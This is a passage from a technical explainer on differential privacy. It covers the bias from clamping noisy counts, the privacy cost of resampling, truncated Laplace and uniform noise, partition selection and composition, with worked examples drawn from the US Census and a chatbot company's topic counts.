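In early versions of the program, population totals were less accurate than expected even when the Bureau had measured them with very little noise. *Bias and Variance of Post-processing in Differential Privacy* (2020) helps explain why by showing that adjusting noisy counts to add up correctly introduces bias only when the counts must also be non-negative. In the Bureau's program, the many empty cells could rise but not fall, which raised the totals too. Abowd and colleagues fixed most of this by working in several passes, estimating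 the large totals first and then holding them nearly fixed while estimating the detailed cells. This also reduced the upward bias in empty cells.

Once a total is fixed, any people added to empty cells must come out of fuller ones. *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection* (2023) compared the raw noisy counts, the processed counts and the record swapping used in earlier censuses. Small racial counts had a systematic bias, though not a large one. The raw noisy counts consistently had the largest errors, and processing reduced them significantly. But processing also makes the errors, which were independent and followed a published distribution, depend on each other in ways that nobody can calculate exactly. The processed errors also depend on confidential values, so the Bureau can't publish their exact distribution.

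The effect of clamping depends on the size of the count. In *Integer Subspace Differential Privacy* (2022), forcing county populations to be non-negative had almost no effect because moderate noise never brought them near zero. *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection* warns that in places with very few residents, the error can be large relative to the population, as it can with swapping.

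### Avoiding the bias

The simplest remedy is to publish the unclamped noisy value as well. This adds no privacy loss, because the clamped value is computed from the unclamped one. A table can have one column of clamped values for reading and another of unclamped values for calculating, with a note that a count of −2 is a small true count plus noise. The Census Bureau has released its noisy measurements as a separate file for this purpose.

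A company that doesn't want to publish negative numbers can keep the unclamped noisy values internally and clamp only the figures it displays. To report the total for a region of 50 small countries, it adds the 50 unclamped counts and clamps the sum. Readers who add up the displayed figures will still get a biased total, so the company should also publish the totals that people are likely to want.

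The company can also adjust all the counts jointly, as the Bureau did. It can find the non-negative counts that are closest to the noisy ones and add up to the noisy total by subtracting the same constant from every noisy count and clamping at 0, with the constant chosen so that the sum is right. In the table of 1,020 topics the constant is about 2.4. The empty topics then contribute about 47 people instead of 500, and the 20 real topics lose about 47 in total. Rescaling works much worse here. Multiplying every clamped count by 412/912 also gives the right total, but a topic with 20 users would be listed with 9. In Liu's simulation rescaling generally did as well as the alternatives or better, but each of the four groups in that simulation had at least 10% of the people.

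A fourth option is to leave out every topic whose noisy count falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 5 and noise of scale 1, only about 3 of the 1,000 empty topics appear, and they add about 20 people in all. But the threshold also hides small topics that have real users, and one with 3 real users appears only 7% of the time.

### Rules that resemble clamping but are not free

The threshold doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee because the company applies it to the noisy count. Many publishers instead leave out categories whose true count is below some minimum and add noise to the rest. The resulting table looks similar but has no differential privacy guarantee. If the minimum is 5 and an attacker already knows of four people in a category, the attacker can conclude from a published figure that there is a fifth.

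A result that is possible under one dataset and impossible under its neighbour is called a distinguishing event. No epsilon covers it, so its whole probability has to fit within delta. Three common shortcuts create such events, each with a probability far above one in a million:

| Rule | Counts under two neighbouring datasets | Result possible only under the higher count | Probability of that result at epsilon 1 |
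|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp noisy counts to the largest exact count in the table | 412 and 411 | 412 | 50% |
| Leave out true counts below 5 | 5 and 4 | Any figure at all | 100% |
| Replace negative results with the exact count | 1 and 0 | Exactly 1 | 18% |

The proof fails if the range comes from the data, because the range then differs between neighbours and so does the set T. Suppose the upper end is the largest true count, which is 412 users for debt. The noisy count for debt exceeds 412 half the time, and the company then publishes exactly 412. If one of those users had left, the upper end would have been 411 and the company could never have published 412. Liu notes that a range centred on the true value would make clamping unbiased, but the midpoint of such a range reveals the true value. A company that needs a range from the data has to estimate it privately, as with a contribution limit.

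If a company publishes only the topics whose true count reaches a minimum, the decision to publish is a second release, made with no noise. Listing only the topics that at least one user raised is the same rule with a minimum of 1. A company that can't list every possible topic in advance can still add noise to the counts of the topics that occur and publish those whose noisy count is above a high enough threshold. A topic with one user must then appear with probability at most delta, because a topic with no users never appears. At epsilon 1 and a delta of one in a million, with each user in one topic, the threshold has to be about 14.

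Suppressing small cells without adding noise is even more fragile. Abowd and colleagues point out that an attacker who learns one hidden value, perhaps from another organisation's table, may be able to reconstruct an arbitrarily large part of the rest by subtraction.

An analyst who checks whether a clamped 0 is really 0 is no longer post-processing, because the check uses the raw data D. The most obvious case is publishing the exact count in place of a negative result. Comparing the finished table with the true counts and redoing it if it looks too far off has the same problem, because the company's decision to publish the table then reveals information about the true counts.

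Abowd and colleagues acknowledge that the census involved some of these departures. The Bureau published each state's total population exactly, which they describe as equivalent to infinite privacy loss for that figure, and their accounting leaves it out. They tuned the program on 2010 data because settings chosen to suit the 2020 data would have leaked information about it. But staff did review the finished 2020 file against the confidential records for errors that looked unacceptable. They flagged none, though Abowd and colleagues concede that the review does not strictly meet the standard.

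## Resampling until the result is valid

Clamping uses only the noisy figure, but resampling goes back to the data. Suppose the small country's true debt count is 3 and the noisy count is −2. A program that resamples discards −2 and adds fresh noise to 3. It uses the true count a second time, so the proof that post-processing causes no further privacy loss no longer applies.

The extra privacy loss arises because the chance of a redraw depends on the true count. With Laplace noise of scale 1, the noisy count is negative 50% of the time when the true count is 0, but only 18% of the time when it is 1. Redrawing spreads that probability over the valid results. Each valid result becomes 2 times as likely under a count of 0, but only 1.23 times as likely under a count of 1. Before, a result near 0 was 2.72 times as likely under 0 as under 1. Now it is 4.44 times as likely. The natural logarithm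 of 4.44 is 1.49, so a release that the company describes as having epsilon 1 really has

ε = 1 + ln(2 − 1/e) ≈ 1.49.

Results of 1 or more become less revealing, with a loss of 0.51 instead of 1, but epsilon depends on the most revealing result. Keeping epsilon at 1 would require a delta of about 4.7%, which is 47,000 times the company's allowance of one in a million. Whole-number Laplace noise does a little better, with a real epsilon of 1.21, because a noisy count of exactly 0 is valid and needs no redraw.

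### The bounded Laplace mechanism

Holohan and colleagues worked out how much more noise resampling needs. For a true value q, Laplace noise of scale b and a fixed range from l to u, redrawing until the result is valid gives the density

f(x) = (1/C_q) · (1/2b) · e^(−|x−q|/b) for x between l and u, and 0 elsewhere, where

C_q = 1 − (1/2)·(e^(−(q−l)/b) + e^(−(u−q)/b)).

C_q is the probability that a single draw lands in the range. The two exponentials come from the tails below l and above u. Dividing by C_q makes the remaining probability add up to 1, but it also makes the scaling depend on the true value q.

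For neighbouring datasets with true values q and q′, the ratio of the two densities at any valid result is at most

(C_q′ / C_q) · e^(Δ/b).

Ordinary Laplace noise has only the second factor. Holohan and colleagues prove that this bound is largest when q sits at the end of the range and q′ lies one full sensitivity inside it. Writing ΔC(b) for C_(l+Δ)/C_l, they arrive at the condition

b ≥ Δ / (ε − ln ΔC(b) − ln(1 − δ)).

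A delta of one in a million adds only about a millionth to the denominator, so it hardly lowers the scale.

For the debt count, l is 0 and u is far away, so ΔC(b) is 2 − e^(−1/b) and the condition has an exact solution:

b = 1 / ln((1 + e^ε)/2).

At epsilon 1 this gives a noise scale of 1.61. Without redraws, Laplace noise at that scale would have an epsilon of 0.62, and the redraws add the other 0.38.

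| Intended epsilon | Real epsilon if the scale is unchanged | Ordinary Laplace scale | Scale needed for resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 10 | 19.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 2 | 3.56 |
| 1 | 1.49 | 1 | 1.61 |
| 3 | 3.67 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

For small epsilon, the privacy loss nearly doubles, and so does the noise needed to correct it. For large epsilon, the excess loss levels off at ln 2, or about 0.69, because redrawing can at most double the probability of any valid result.

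At the other extreme, when the sensitivity equals the width of the range, resampling doesn't require a larger noise scale. Suppose each user's phone adds noise to that user's own score, which lies between 0 and 1, before uploading it. The two furthest scores are 0 and 1, and a draw is equally likely to be invalid at either end of the range. C_q is therefore the same for both and cancels out, so the ordinary scale is enough. This doesn't apply to a count over many users, because one user changes the count by 1 and the range is much wider.

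### Finding the scale

With two finite limits, b appears on both sides of the condition and has to be found by a search. Holohan and colleagues define

f(b) = Δ / (ε − ln ΔC(b) − ln(1 − δ))

and look for the b at which f(b) = b. They prove that there is exactly one, and that it lies between the ordinary scale b₀ and f(b₀). Because f falls or stays level as b grows, a program can halve that interval repeatedly. For the debt count it goes like this:

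1. The ordinary scale is 1 and f(1) is 1.96, so the answer lies between 1 and 1.96.
2. The midpoint is 1.48. Since f(1.48) is 1.67, which is larger, 1.48 is too small.
3. The next midpoint is 1.72. Since f(1.72) is 1.58, which is smaller, 1.72 is more than enough.

After ten halvings, the interval is less than 0.001 wide, around 1.61. Any larger scale also meets the guarantee, so a program that stops early should return the upper end of its interval.

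This scale applies to every true value. A count of 412 will practically never need a redraw, but its noise must still have scale 1.61, which widens its 95% margin from ±3.0 to ±4.8. Croft, Sack and Shi (2020), in *Differential Privacy Via a Truncated and Normalized Laplace Mechanism*, try to avoid this extra noise by letting the scale shrink as the true value moves away from the limit. At epsilon 1, their formula gives a scale of 1.59 for a count of 0, 1.30 for a count of 1 and almost exactly 1 for a count of 412.

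The saving breaks the pure guarantee. Their proof assumes that the most revealing result lies at the limit of the range, but the ratio between two Laplace densities with different scales grows without bound in the far tail. For counts of 0 and 1, the privacy loss passes 1 once the published figure exceeds about 11, and keeps growing as the figure increases. Such figures are rare, but keeping epsilon at 1 would require a delta of about 160 in a million.

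### Methods that left out the correction or overdid it

In 2013, Vaidya and colleagues published a differentially private version of naive Bayes, a simple classifier that uses the mean and standard deviation of each feature. They redrew the noise until each standard deviation was positive but did not change the noise scale, so the method does not provide the claimed privacy. Liu made the same mistake in writing that resampling at the ordinary scale meets the full guarantee. Holohan and colleagues found both mistakes.

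Other methods doubled the scale. Zhang and colleagues (2012) added noise to the function that a regression minimises and reran the procedure whenever the noisy function had no minimum. They halved epsilon to allow for the reruns. Doubling the scale of Laplace noise is always safe, but Holohan and colleagues point out that it can be excessive. For the debt count, it gives a scale of 2, which is 24% more than necessary.

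### Gaussian noise is different

Resampling Gaussian noise can be free. Fu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Truncated Laplace and Gaussian mechanisms of RDP*, measure privacy by the Rényi divergence. Where epsilon limits the largest ratio between two distributions P and Q, the Rényi divergence of order α averages the ratio after raising it to a power:

D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α−1)) · ln E[(P(x)/Q(x))^α], with x drawn from Q.

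For ordinary Gaussian noise the divergence is αΔ²/(2σ²), and standard formulas convert it to epsilon and delta. Fu and colleagues prove that redrawing until the result falls in a fixed range never raises the divergence above this value, whatever the range. Hu, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Amplification for the Gaussian Mechanism via Bounded Support*, prove the same for ranges centred on zero. A publisher who calculates the guarantee from this divergence can redraw and keep the same σ.

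In the debt count, Laplace noise already puts the loss at its limit for half of all releases, so any extra factor from redrawing takes it over. Gaussian noise with σ = 4.2 leaves plenty of room below the limit. For a published figure of 0, the loss between true counts of 0 and 1 is 0.03 without redraws and 0.20 with them, far below 1. The results that count toward delta lie about 18 users from the true count, and redrawing negative figures does not make them more of a problem. Calculated directly, delta for σ = 4.2 is at most one in a million at epsilon 1, whatever the true count.

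Fu and colleagues also state a result for Laplace noise, but it holds only for three kinds of range. All three exclude both of the true values being compared, so none fits a count that can be anything from 0 upwards.

Hu and colleagues extend the Gaussian result by calculating the privacy loss for the dataset actually in use instead of the worst possible one. They find that this loss shrinks as the true value moves towards the edge of the range and beyond. When they fine-tuned an image classifier to 98% accuracy on a standard image dataset, resampling reduced the data-specific epsilon by more than 32%. However, a company can't simply publish this epsilon beside its statistics, because it is computed from private data. Hu and colleagues advise against publishing it unconditionally.

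### A pure guarantee from Gaussian noise

Gaussian noise can't give the pure guarantee on an unlimited range, but Chen and Hale (2022), in *The Bounded Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, show that a fixed, finite range makes it possible. If the result and the true value both lie in a range of width w, they can't be further apart than w, so the ratio of the two normal densities is at most

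exp( (w + Δ/2) · Δ / σ² ).

Chen and Hale multiply this by the correction for redraws, as in the Laplace case, and obtain

σ² ≥ (w + Δ/2) · Δ / (ε − ln ΔC(σ)).

ΔC(σ) again compares the chances that results from two neighbouring true values land in the range, now for normal noise. Since σ appears on both sides of the condition, Chen and Hale find σ by the same halving search, starting from the value without the correction. Their condition is sufficient but slightly too strict. It combines the worst density ratio, which occurs only when the true value and the result are at opposite ends of the range, with the worst correction, which occurs only when they are at the same end.

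To give a pure guarantee, resampled Gaussian noise must grow with the width of the allowed range, which makes it a poor choice for counts. If the country has 1,000 users and the company allows results from 0 to 1,000, σ must be about 32. With a delta of one in a million, a σ of 4.2 would be enough, and resampled Laplace noise has a standard deviation of about 2.3. Almost all the extra noise protects against results that practically never happen. With σ = 4.2, the privacy loss would become enormous only if a true count of 412 came out as 0, which is 98 standard deviations away, but the pure guarantee has to cover that result too.

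Chen and Hale compare their mechanism with the one in Liu (2016), in *Generalized Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*. Liu's formula covers a family of distributions that includes both Laplace and Gaussian noise, and allows for redraws by halving epsilon. For a single statistic with Gaussian noise, it gives exactly twice the variance that Chen and Hale start from. (Clamping Gaussian noise to a finite range can also meet the pure guarantee, but Liu found no formula for the scale.)

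The test case was a network of 10 nodes. The program published one node's number of links and a measure of how well connected the whole network was. Neighbouring networks differed by two links.

| Epsilon | Variance of the noise, Liu | Variance of the noise, Chen and Hale | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,320 | 857.5 | 35.0% |
| 1 | 132 | 84.3 | 36.1% |
| 3 | 44 | 27.2 | 38.2% |

Even with this reduction, a reader would learn little more from either published figure than from a random number. At epsilon 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 9.2 before redraws (a variance of 84.3), while the two numbers have ranges only 8 and 10 wide. Whatever the true value, the least likely result in the range is still more than half as likely as the most likely one.

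### The number of redraws can also leak

The corrected scale protects the published figure but not the program's running time. Awan and Rao (2021), in *Privacy-Aware Rejection Sampling*, treat the running time as a second output. The number of draws follows a geometric distribution with success probability C_q, which depends on the true value. They prove that the running time has no finite epsilon unless this probability is the same for every dataset.

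In the debt example with scale 1.61, a draw is valid 50% of the time if the true count is 0 and 73% of the time if it is 1. Needing five draws is therefore about eight times as likely with a count of 0 as with a count of 1, and each further draw multiplies that ratio by 1.86. Someone who can tell how many draws the program needed thus learns something about the true count. This matters for a live system that answers outsiders' queries, but hardly at all for a table that a company publishes once a month.

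Awan and Rao propose several remedies, including padding the program's running time to match the worst possible dataset and fixing the number of draws in advance. At least half of all draws are valid for the debt count, so a program that always makes 20 draws and publishes the first valid one has less than a one-in-a-million chance of finding none. The publisher adds that probability to delta. Holohan and colleagues mention another method that needs no loop, in which the program draws a single uniform random number and converts it directly into a value from the bounded distribution.

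### When resampling is worth its price

Clamping is better for tables of counts. Liu proves that resampling is at least as biased as clamping even at equal scales. With the corrected scale, an empty topic averages 1.61, compared with 0.5 under clamping, and the table of 1,020 topics would add up to about 2,025 users instead of 912. Liu also proves that resampling never gives a larger mean squared error than unbounded noise, but this holds only at equal scales. With the corrected scale, the mean squared error for an empty topic is 5.2, compared with 2 for unbounded noise and 1 after clamping.

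Resampling also rules out the simplest remedy for bias, which is to publish the unclamped counts alongside the bounded ones. A company that resamples has no unbounded version of the same figures, so it would have to publish another noisy count with its own epsilon.

Resampling makes more sense for a variance that later calculations will divide by. Suppose the company publishes the variance of messages per user, with each user capped at 10 messages and a known total of 400 users. One user can change the variance by at most 0.25. If the true variance is 0.5, then at epsilon 1 a clamped result is exactly 0 about 7% of the time, and every later division by it fails. Resampling avoids this but requires raising the noise scale from 0.25 to 0.40.

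Resampling can still return a number close to 0. In this example the result is below 0.01 about four times in a thousand, and dividing by it would inflate the answer more than fiftyfold. A company can often do better by clamping to a small positive floor, such as 0.05, that it chooses without looking at the data. Clamping this way prevents both zero and near-zero results and needs no extra noise, though about 8% of results will then equal the floor. If so many identical values would distort the later analysis, the company can instead resample until the result is above the floor. Resampling needs the least extra noise when epsilon is large, or when the noise is Gaussian and the company already accepts a delta.

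## Adding noise that has a hard limit

Clamping and resampling keep the published figure inside a fixed range. Truncated noise instead limits the error, so the debt count can be wrong by at most some amount A, whatever the true count is. Some software needs this guarantee. *Learning Numeric Optimal Differentially Private Truncated Additive Mechanisms* (Sommer, Abfalterer and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of real-time operating systems, which can't tolerate an occasional huge deviation.

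### Why the pure guarantee is out of reach

Picture the curve of possible results for a true count of 411, and the same curve shifted one place to the right for a true count of 412. The two overlap almost everywhere, but each has an end that the other doesn't reach:

| Published figure | True count 411 | True count 412 |
|---|---|---|
| From 411 − A up to 412 − A | Possible | Impossible |
| From 412 − A to 411 + A | Possible | Possible |
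| Above 411 + A, up to 412 + A | Impossible | Possible |

Results in the first and last rows are distinguishing events, which Sommer and colleagues define as results with infinite privacy loss. The loss is infinite because its formula divides by a probability of zero, so no epsilon covers these results. Delta must therefore be at least the probability that the noise lands between A − 1 and A, the last stretch of its range. No choice of A makes that probability zero, so bounded noise can't give the pure guarantee, which requires a delta of zero.

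The table has two such rows, but delta doesn't have to cover their sum. Case, Honaker and Movahedi (2021) point out in *The Privacy-preserving Padding Problem* that only one of the two datasets is real, and each can produce only one of the two rows. A publisher can therefore cut off both ends of the noise with the same delta needed to cut off one.

### The truncated Laplace distribution

Geng and colleagues looked for the least noise that satisfies this constraint. Where the two curves overlap, the noise density may fall by a factor of at most e^ε over a distance of one sensitivity Δ. If it falls more slowly, it wastes probability on large errors. So their density falls at exactly that rate until delta can cover what is left, and then drops to zero:

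f(x) = B · e^(−ε|x|/Δ) for x between −A and A, and 0 elsewhere.

Two conditions fix A and B. The total probability must be 1, and the last stretch of length Δ must hold probability δ:

2B · (Δ/ε) · (1 − e^(−εA/Δ)) = 1,

B · (Δ/ε) · (e^ε − 1) · e^(−εA/Δ) = δ.

Dividing the second by the first removes B:

(e^ε − 1) / (2 · (e^(εA/Δ) − 1)) = δ,

and solving for A gives

A = (Δ/ε) · ln(1 + (e^ε − 1)/(2δ)).

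This is private because, for any set of results, the probability under one dataset exceeds e^ε times the probability under the other by at most δ. Results that both datasets can produce add nothing to this excess, so it is largest for the set of results that only one dataset can produce, which has probability δ.

A program can generate this noise by drawing ordinary Laplace noise and redrawing whenever the value falls outside ±A. Redrawing weakened privacy when the company redrew negative counts, because the chance of a redraw depended on the true count. Here the cut-off is the same distance from every true count, so the correction factor is the same for both datasets and cancels, and the scale can stay at Δ/ε.

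### What the limit buys

For the debt count, with epsilon 1 and delta one in a million, A is ln(859,142), or about 13.7. If the true count is 412, the published count is always between 398.3 and 425.7. The average error is 0.99998, compared with 1 for plain Laplace noise, and 95% of draws still lie within 3.0 of zero. The limit changes little because plain Laplace noise exceeds 13.7 in size only about 1.2 times in a million releases.

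A stricter delta moves the limit outwards slowly. At one in a billion it is 20.6.

So for this count the company gives up the pure guarantee for almost no gain in accuracy. Plain Laplace noise is the better choice if an error of 14 or 15 once in a million releases would do no harm. Truncation is worth considering only when something depends on the error having a hard limit.

Geng and colleagues report a much larger gain, but they compare their noise with Balle and Wang's exactly calibrated Gaussian. They plotted the two for epsilon between 0.0001 and 10 and delta between one in a million and 0.1, and truncated Laplace noise had the smaller average error and the smaller variance everywhere. In the debt count the average error is 1.0 against 3.4, and the variance 2 against 18. Nearly all of that gap is the advantage that plain Laplace noise already has for a single statistic, and it disappears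 in tables in which one person affects many figures. (*A Bounded-Noise Mechanism for Differential Privacy* designs noise with a hard limit for that case.)

They also proved lower bounds on the average error of any added noise, by cutting the noise distribution into small steps and treating the search for the best one as a linear program. As epsilon shrinks towards zero, the ratio of the lower bound to the error of truncated Laplace noise rises to at least 1 − 2δ, so hardly any room for improvement is left. For a fixed epsilon and a tiny delta, the proof guarantees only a ratio of

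ε / (e^ε − 1),

which is 0.95 at epsilon 0.1 but 0.58 at epsilon 1. Truncated Laplace noise is therefore provably close to the best for small epsilon. At epsilon 1 the proof leaves open an average error anywhere between 0.58 and 1. Earlier work by Geng and Viswanath found that the best noise for the pure guarantee has a density shaped like a staircase, and its average error at epsilon 1 is 0.96, so the known room for improvement is small.

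### Uniform noise

As epsilon approaches zero, the density can fall less and less inside the range, and truncated Laplace noise flattens into uniform noise between −Δ/(2δ) and Δ/(2δ). In this limit, the privacy guarantee depends only on delta.

Suppose the company adds a random whole number from −3 to 3, each with probability 1/7. If the true count is 412, the published figure is 415 one time in seven, and 415 is impossible if the true count is 411. The other six results are equally likely under both counts, so they give no information about which is true. This noise therefore has epsilon 0 and a delta of 1/7, about 143,000 times the company's allowance. Accepting a larger epsilon doesn't reduce delta, because each result either gives no information or rules out one of the counts. If the company publishes the count ten times with fresh noise, the observer has a 79% chance of seeing at least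 one result that rules out 411.

A delta of one in a million requires uniform noise of about ±500,000, which gives an average error of 250,000. Case and colleagues work out the same trade-off for a method they had seen used in practice, padding a dataset with a random number of fake records between 0 and N. With one user per record, delta is 1/(N + 1), which is far too large unless N is comparable to the size of the dataset.

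Truncated Laplace noise cuts the error noticeably when delta is as large as epsilon. When both are one in a million, its average error is 81% lower than that of plain Laplace noise at the same epsilon. But the error is still about 189,000, so those settings are impractical for a count.

### What delta means here

The debt count has a delta of one in a million under both truncated Laplace noise and Gaussian noise with σ = 4.2, but the two fail in different ways. Suppose the true count is 412, and an observer who knows everyone's data except one user's can tell only that it is 411 or 412.

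With truncated noise, the odds shift by a factor of at most e in all but one release in a million. In the remaining one, the noise exceeds 12.7 and the observer becomes certain that the user asked about debt. With Gaussian noise, the odds shift by more than a factor of e in about 20 releases per million. They shift by more than e^1.5 (about 4.5) only about once in four billion releases, and no result ever makes the observer certain. Delta combines how often the limit is exceeded with how far, so a rare complete disclosure can give the same delta as a more frequent small excess.

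An observer still has to know the rest of the data to be certain about one user. Anyone else learns only that the true count is within 13.7 of the published figure, which the company had already promised.

Geng and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest attaching an arbitrarily light tail beyond A, so that every result is possible under every dataset, but they don't work out a design. Suppose the tail falls by a factor of e^10 for each additional user. An observer who sees a result in the stretch that used to be impossible for 411 can no longer be certain, but the odds still shift by a factor of about 22,000. A 50% suspicion becomes 99.995%, so the user is hardly better off. If the tail instead keeps falling at the original rate, the noise becomes plain Laplace noise again, with the pure guarantee.

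The Rényi divergence between two shifted truncated distributions is infinite because it averages a ratio that is infinite at the ends. Methods that use such averages to add up privacy losses therefore fail on truncated noise unless they treat the distinguishing events separately. For this reason, Sommer and colleagues had to extend the moments accountant, which is one of these methods.

### Counts that are never too high, or never too low

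The hard limit lets the company choose the direction of the error. Suppose it wants to announce a minimum number of users who asked about debt, and wants that minimum always to be correct. It adds truncated Laplace noise and subtracts the limit, 13.7. For a true count of 412, the result lies between 384.7 and 412 and averages 398.3. Subtracting a public constant is post-processing, so the privacy guarantee stays the same, and a reader who wants an unbiased estimate can add 13.7 back.

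Plain Laplace noise minus 13.7 would overstate the count about once in 1.7 million releases. That hardly matters for an announcement, but some algorithms need a guarantee that the noisy value is never too high. In *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations*, Kothari, Manurangsi and Velingker (2021) need to pick a candidate solution privately and be sure that its score reaches a threshold. They add Laplace noise centred on −14.8 (for sensitivity 1 and the settings of the debt count) and conditioned on being negative. If the noisy score reaches the threshold, the true score must too, but the method sometimes rejects candidates whose true scores are only slightly above the threshold.

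Adding 13.7 instead gives a figure that is never too low. Case and colleagues illustrate this with a dinner party where Jane wants to murder Lord Edgware and hopes to learn from the number of guests whether he will attend. The butler needs a number that hides whether any one guest is coming but still provides enough food for everyone. The same problem arises when an eavesdropper can see how many encrypted rows a database returns. The database can hide the number by adding fake rows, which the recipient discards, but it can't leave out real ones. It adds 13.7 rows on average at epsilon 1 and 25.4 at epsilon 0.5.

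*Counting on Dummies* (Feldman, McMillan and Talwar, 2026) applies the idea to model training across many devices, where a server can count the messages it receives in each step. Devices send a random number of dummy messages but can't delete each other's real ones, so the noise can't be negative. The probability that they send no dummies must be at most δ, because the server would then see a count too low to include one more user. For a single count, the average padding must grow in proportion to (1/ε)·ln(1/δ), whatever distribution the noise follows. This is why the average padding is 13.7, whereas ordinary two-sided noise would have an average error of 1.

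Case and colleagues also propose negative binomial noise, which is never negative. At epsilon 0.5 and delta one in a million, they calculate an average padding of about 23 rows, slightly less than with truncated Laplace noise. However, they prove only that the probabilities don't fall too steeply to the right of the peak, and the probabilities rise too steeply to the left of it. Adding one row is about nine times as likely as adding none, while epsilon 0.5 allows a factor of only 1.65. Including every outcome that exceeds this limit raises delta from one in a million to about 1,100 in a million. Feldman and colleagues also use negative binomial noise, but they avoid this mistake by calculating the privacy loss numerically over the whole distribution.

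### Deciding which rare categories to name

So far the company has known in advance that debt is one of its categories. If software generates the topics from the chats themselves, the presence of a row can expose a user. Suppose exactly one user asked about the debts of a bankrupt ferry operator. To protect this user, the company needs a threshold on the noisy counts. The remaining question is which rule lets the company publish the most topics while still protecting the user.

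Desfontaines, Voss and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially private partition selection*, found the best possible rule for the case in which each user belongs to one category. Let π(n) be the probability of naming a category with n users. A category with no users never appears in the data, so π(0) is 0. For neighbouring counts the definition of differential privacy requires

π(n + 1) ≤ e^ε · π(n) + δ,

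1 − π(n) ≤ e^ε · (1 − π(n + 1)) + δ.

The first line limits how fast the chance of being named can rise, and the second limits how fast the chance of being left out can fall. The best rule takes the largest value that both lines allow at every step. With one user, π(1) is at most e^ε · 0 + δ, so the ferry company appears with probability at most one in a million. With two users the probability is 3.7 in a million, and it then grows by a factor close to e with each user. If delta were 0, the first line would keep π at 0 for every n, so under the pure guarantee a company can name only categories it already had on a list.

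Truncated noise comes close to the best rule. The company adds whole-number Laplace noise, cut off at ±k, to the number of users in each category that occurs, and names the categories whose noisy count is above k. The smallest sufficient limit is

k = (1/ε) · ln((e^ε + 2δ − 1) / ((e^ε + 1) · δ)), rounded up,

which is 14 in the running example. The hard limit is what makes the proof short. Imagine that the company added noise to every conceivable topic, including the countless ones that nobody raised, and then dropped every result of 14 or less. An empty topic can never exceed 14, so this imaginary procedure publishes exactly the same table as the real one. In the imaginary procedure, dropping results is post-processing of noisy counts that are already private.

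At epsilon 1 and delta one in a million, the probability that a category appears is:

| Users in the category | Best possible rule | Plain Laplace noise, threshold 14.1 | Truncated whole-number noise, k = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 0.4 in a million |
| 5 | 86 in a million | 55 in a million | 33 in a million |
| 10 | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| 14 | 70% | 44% | 27% |
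| 15 | 89% | 79% | 73% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% |

In this example truncated noise does worse than a plain Laplace threshold, because rounding 13.04 up to 14 leaves more than half of delta unused. If the company accepts a delta of 1.05 in a million, k falls to 13 and truncated noise nearly matches the best rule. Desfontaines and colleagues prove that the match is exact whenever the formula for k gives a whole number. They find the largest gains over Laplace thresholds at small epsilon, and no significant gain above epsilon 1.

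The company can publish the noisy count beside the name without further privacy loss, because the count was already part of the private result. These counts are unreliable near the threshold. A category with 10 users appears only if its noise is at least 5, and one with 14 users only if its noise is at least 1. When they appear, the average noisy count is about 15.6 for both.

Delta matters more here than it did for the debt count. There, only an observer who knew all the other data could exploit a failure, but anyone can read the name of a topic. The failures are also independent, so if ten million users each raised a topic that nobody else did, about ten of those topics would appear in every release, even under the best rule.

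For categories on a public list, the company can choose a lower threshold for the same noisy counts. With noise of up to ±14, a threshold of 0 would miss a category with one user 27% of the time, because its noisy count would fall to 0 or below, although Desfontaines and colleagues write that this threshold guarantees no occupied category is missed. A threshold of −14 would give that guarantee, but it would also list practically every empty category.

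All this assumes one category per user. If each user can appear in four, the simplest solution gives each appearance a quarter of epsilon and a quarter of delta. A category then needs about 53 users for an even chance of being named. Desfontaines and colleagues recommend splitting the budget for up to three categories per user and using Gaussian noise with a threshold for more than three. Google's *Partition Selection (Truncated Geometric Thresholding)* describes an open-source implementation in C++ and Go, and the company's pipeline tool Privacy-On-Beam splits the budget this way.

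Harrison and Manurangsi (2026) give a rule that does better than Gaussian noise when users have many categories and the company needs only the category names. In *Optimal partition selection with Rényi differential privacy*, they tested it on six collections of text, treating each word as a category and letting each user contribute up to 100 words. At epsilon 1 and a delta of one in 100,000, replacing the Gaussian step in two leading algorithms with this rule raised the number of words released by 13% to 24%. The rule produces no noisy counts, so a company that also wants counts would have to use more of the privacy budget to release them.

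### Searching for better truncated noise by computer

Researchers have also used computers to search for the best shape. Sommer and colleagues represent the noise as a list of probabilities, one for each small step between −A and A. They adjust the list by gradient descent to reduce the sum of two penalties, one for delta at a fixed epsilon and one for the size of the error. For a single release, the search produced a truncated version of the staircase, slightly better than the known one. For 128 releases from the same data, with error measured by standard deviation, it produced a shape almost indistinguishable from a truncated Gaussian.

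Harrison and Manurangsi pose the search as a convex optimisation problem, so any local optimum is also a global one. They fix the number of users at which a category must always appear and look for the noise with the smallest Rényi divergence. At high orders of the divergence, where the worst results dominate, the best noise approaches truncated whole-number Laplace noise. At lower orders, which suit repeated releases, it has a flatter peak and thinner tails. They also find that adding noise to the count can't match the privacy of their best naming rule at these lower orders, even when both methods name categories equally often. They attribute the difference to releasing the count.

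## Adding up the privacy cost of many statistics

A company seldom publishes just one noisy count. Suppose the chatbot company releases a table of 100 topics, and its most active users have asked about every one of them. Removing such a user lowers all 100 counts by 1. The company wants the whole table to have epsilon 1 and a delta of one in a million, the same guarantee that the debt count had by itself. (If each user could appear under only one topic, the table would cost no more than a single count.)

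How much noise this takes depends on the shape of the noise and on how the company adds up the privacy losses. With Gaussian noise, the crudest way of adding them requires a standard deviation of about 410 per count, while the exact way requires about 42.

### Basic composition

Under basic composition, the epsilons and the deltas each add up, so the company can give each count an epsilon of 0.01 and a delta of one in 100 million. Laplace noise then has a scale of 1/0.01 = 100 and a standard deviation of 141.

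Truncated Laplace noise has the same scale, and the formula for its limit gives

A = 100 · ln(1 + (e^0.01 − 1)/(2 · 10⁻⁸)) ≈ 1,313.

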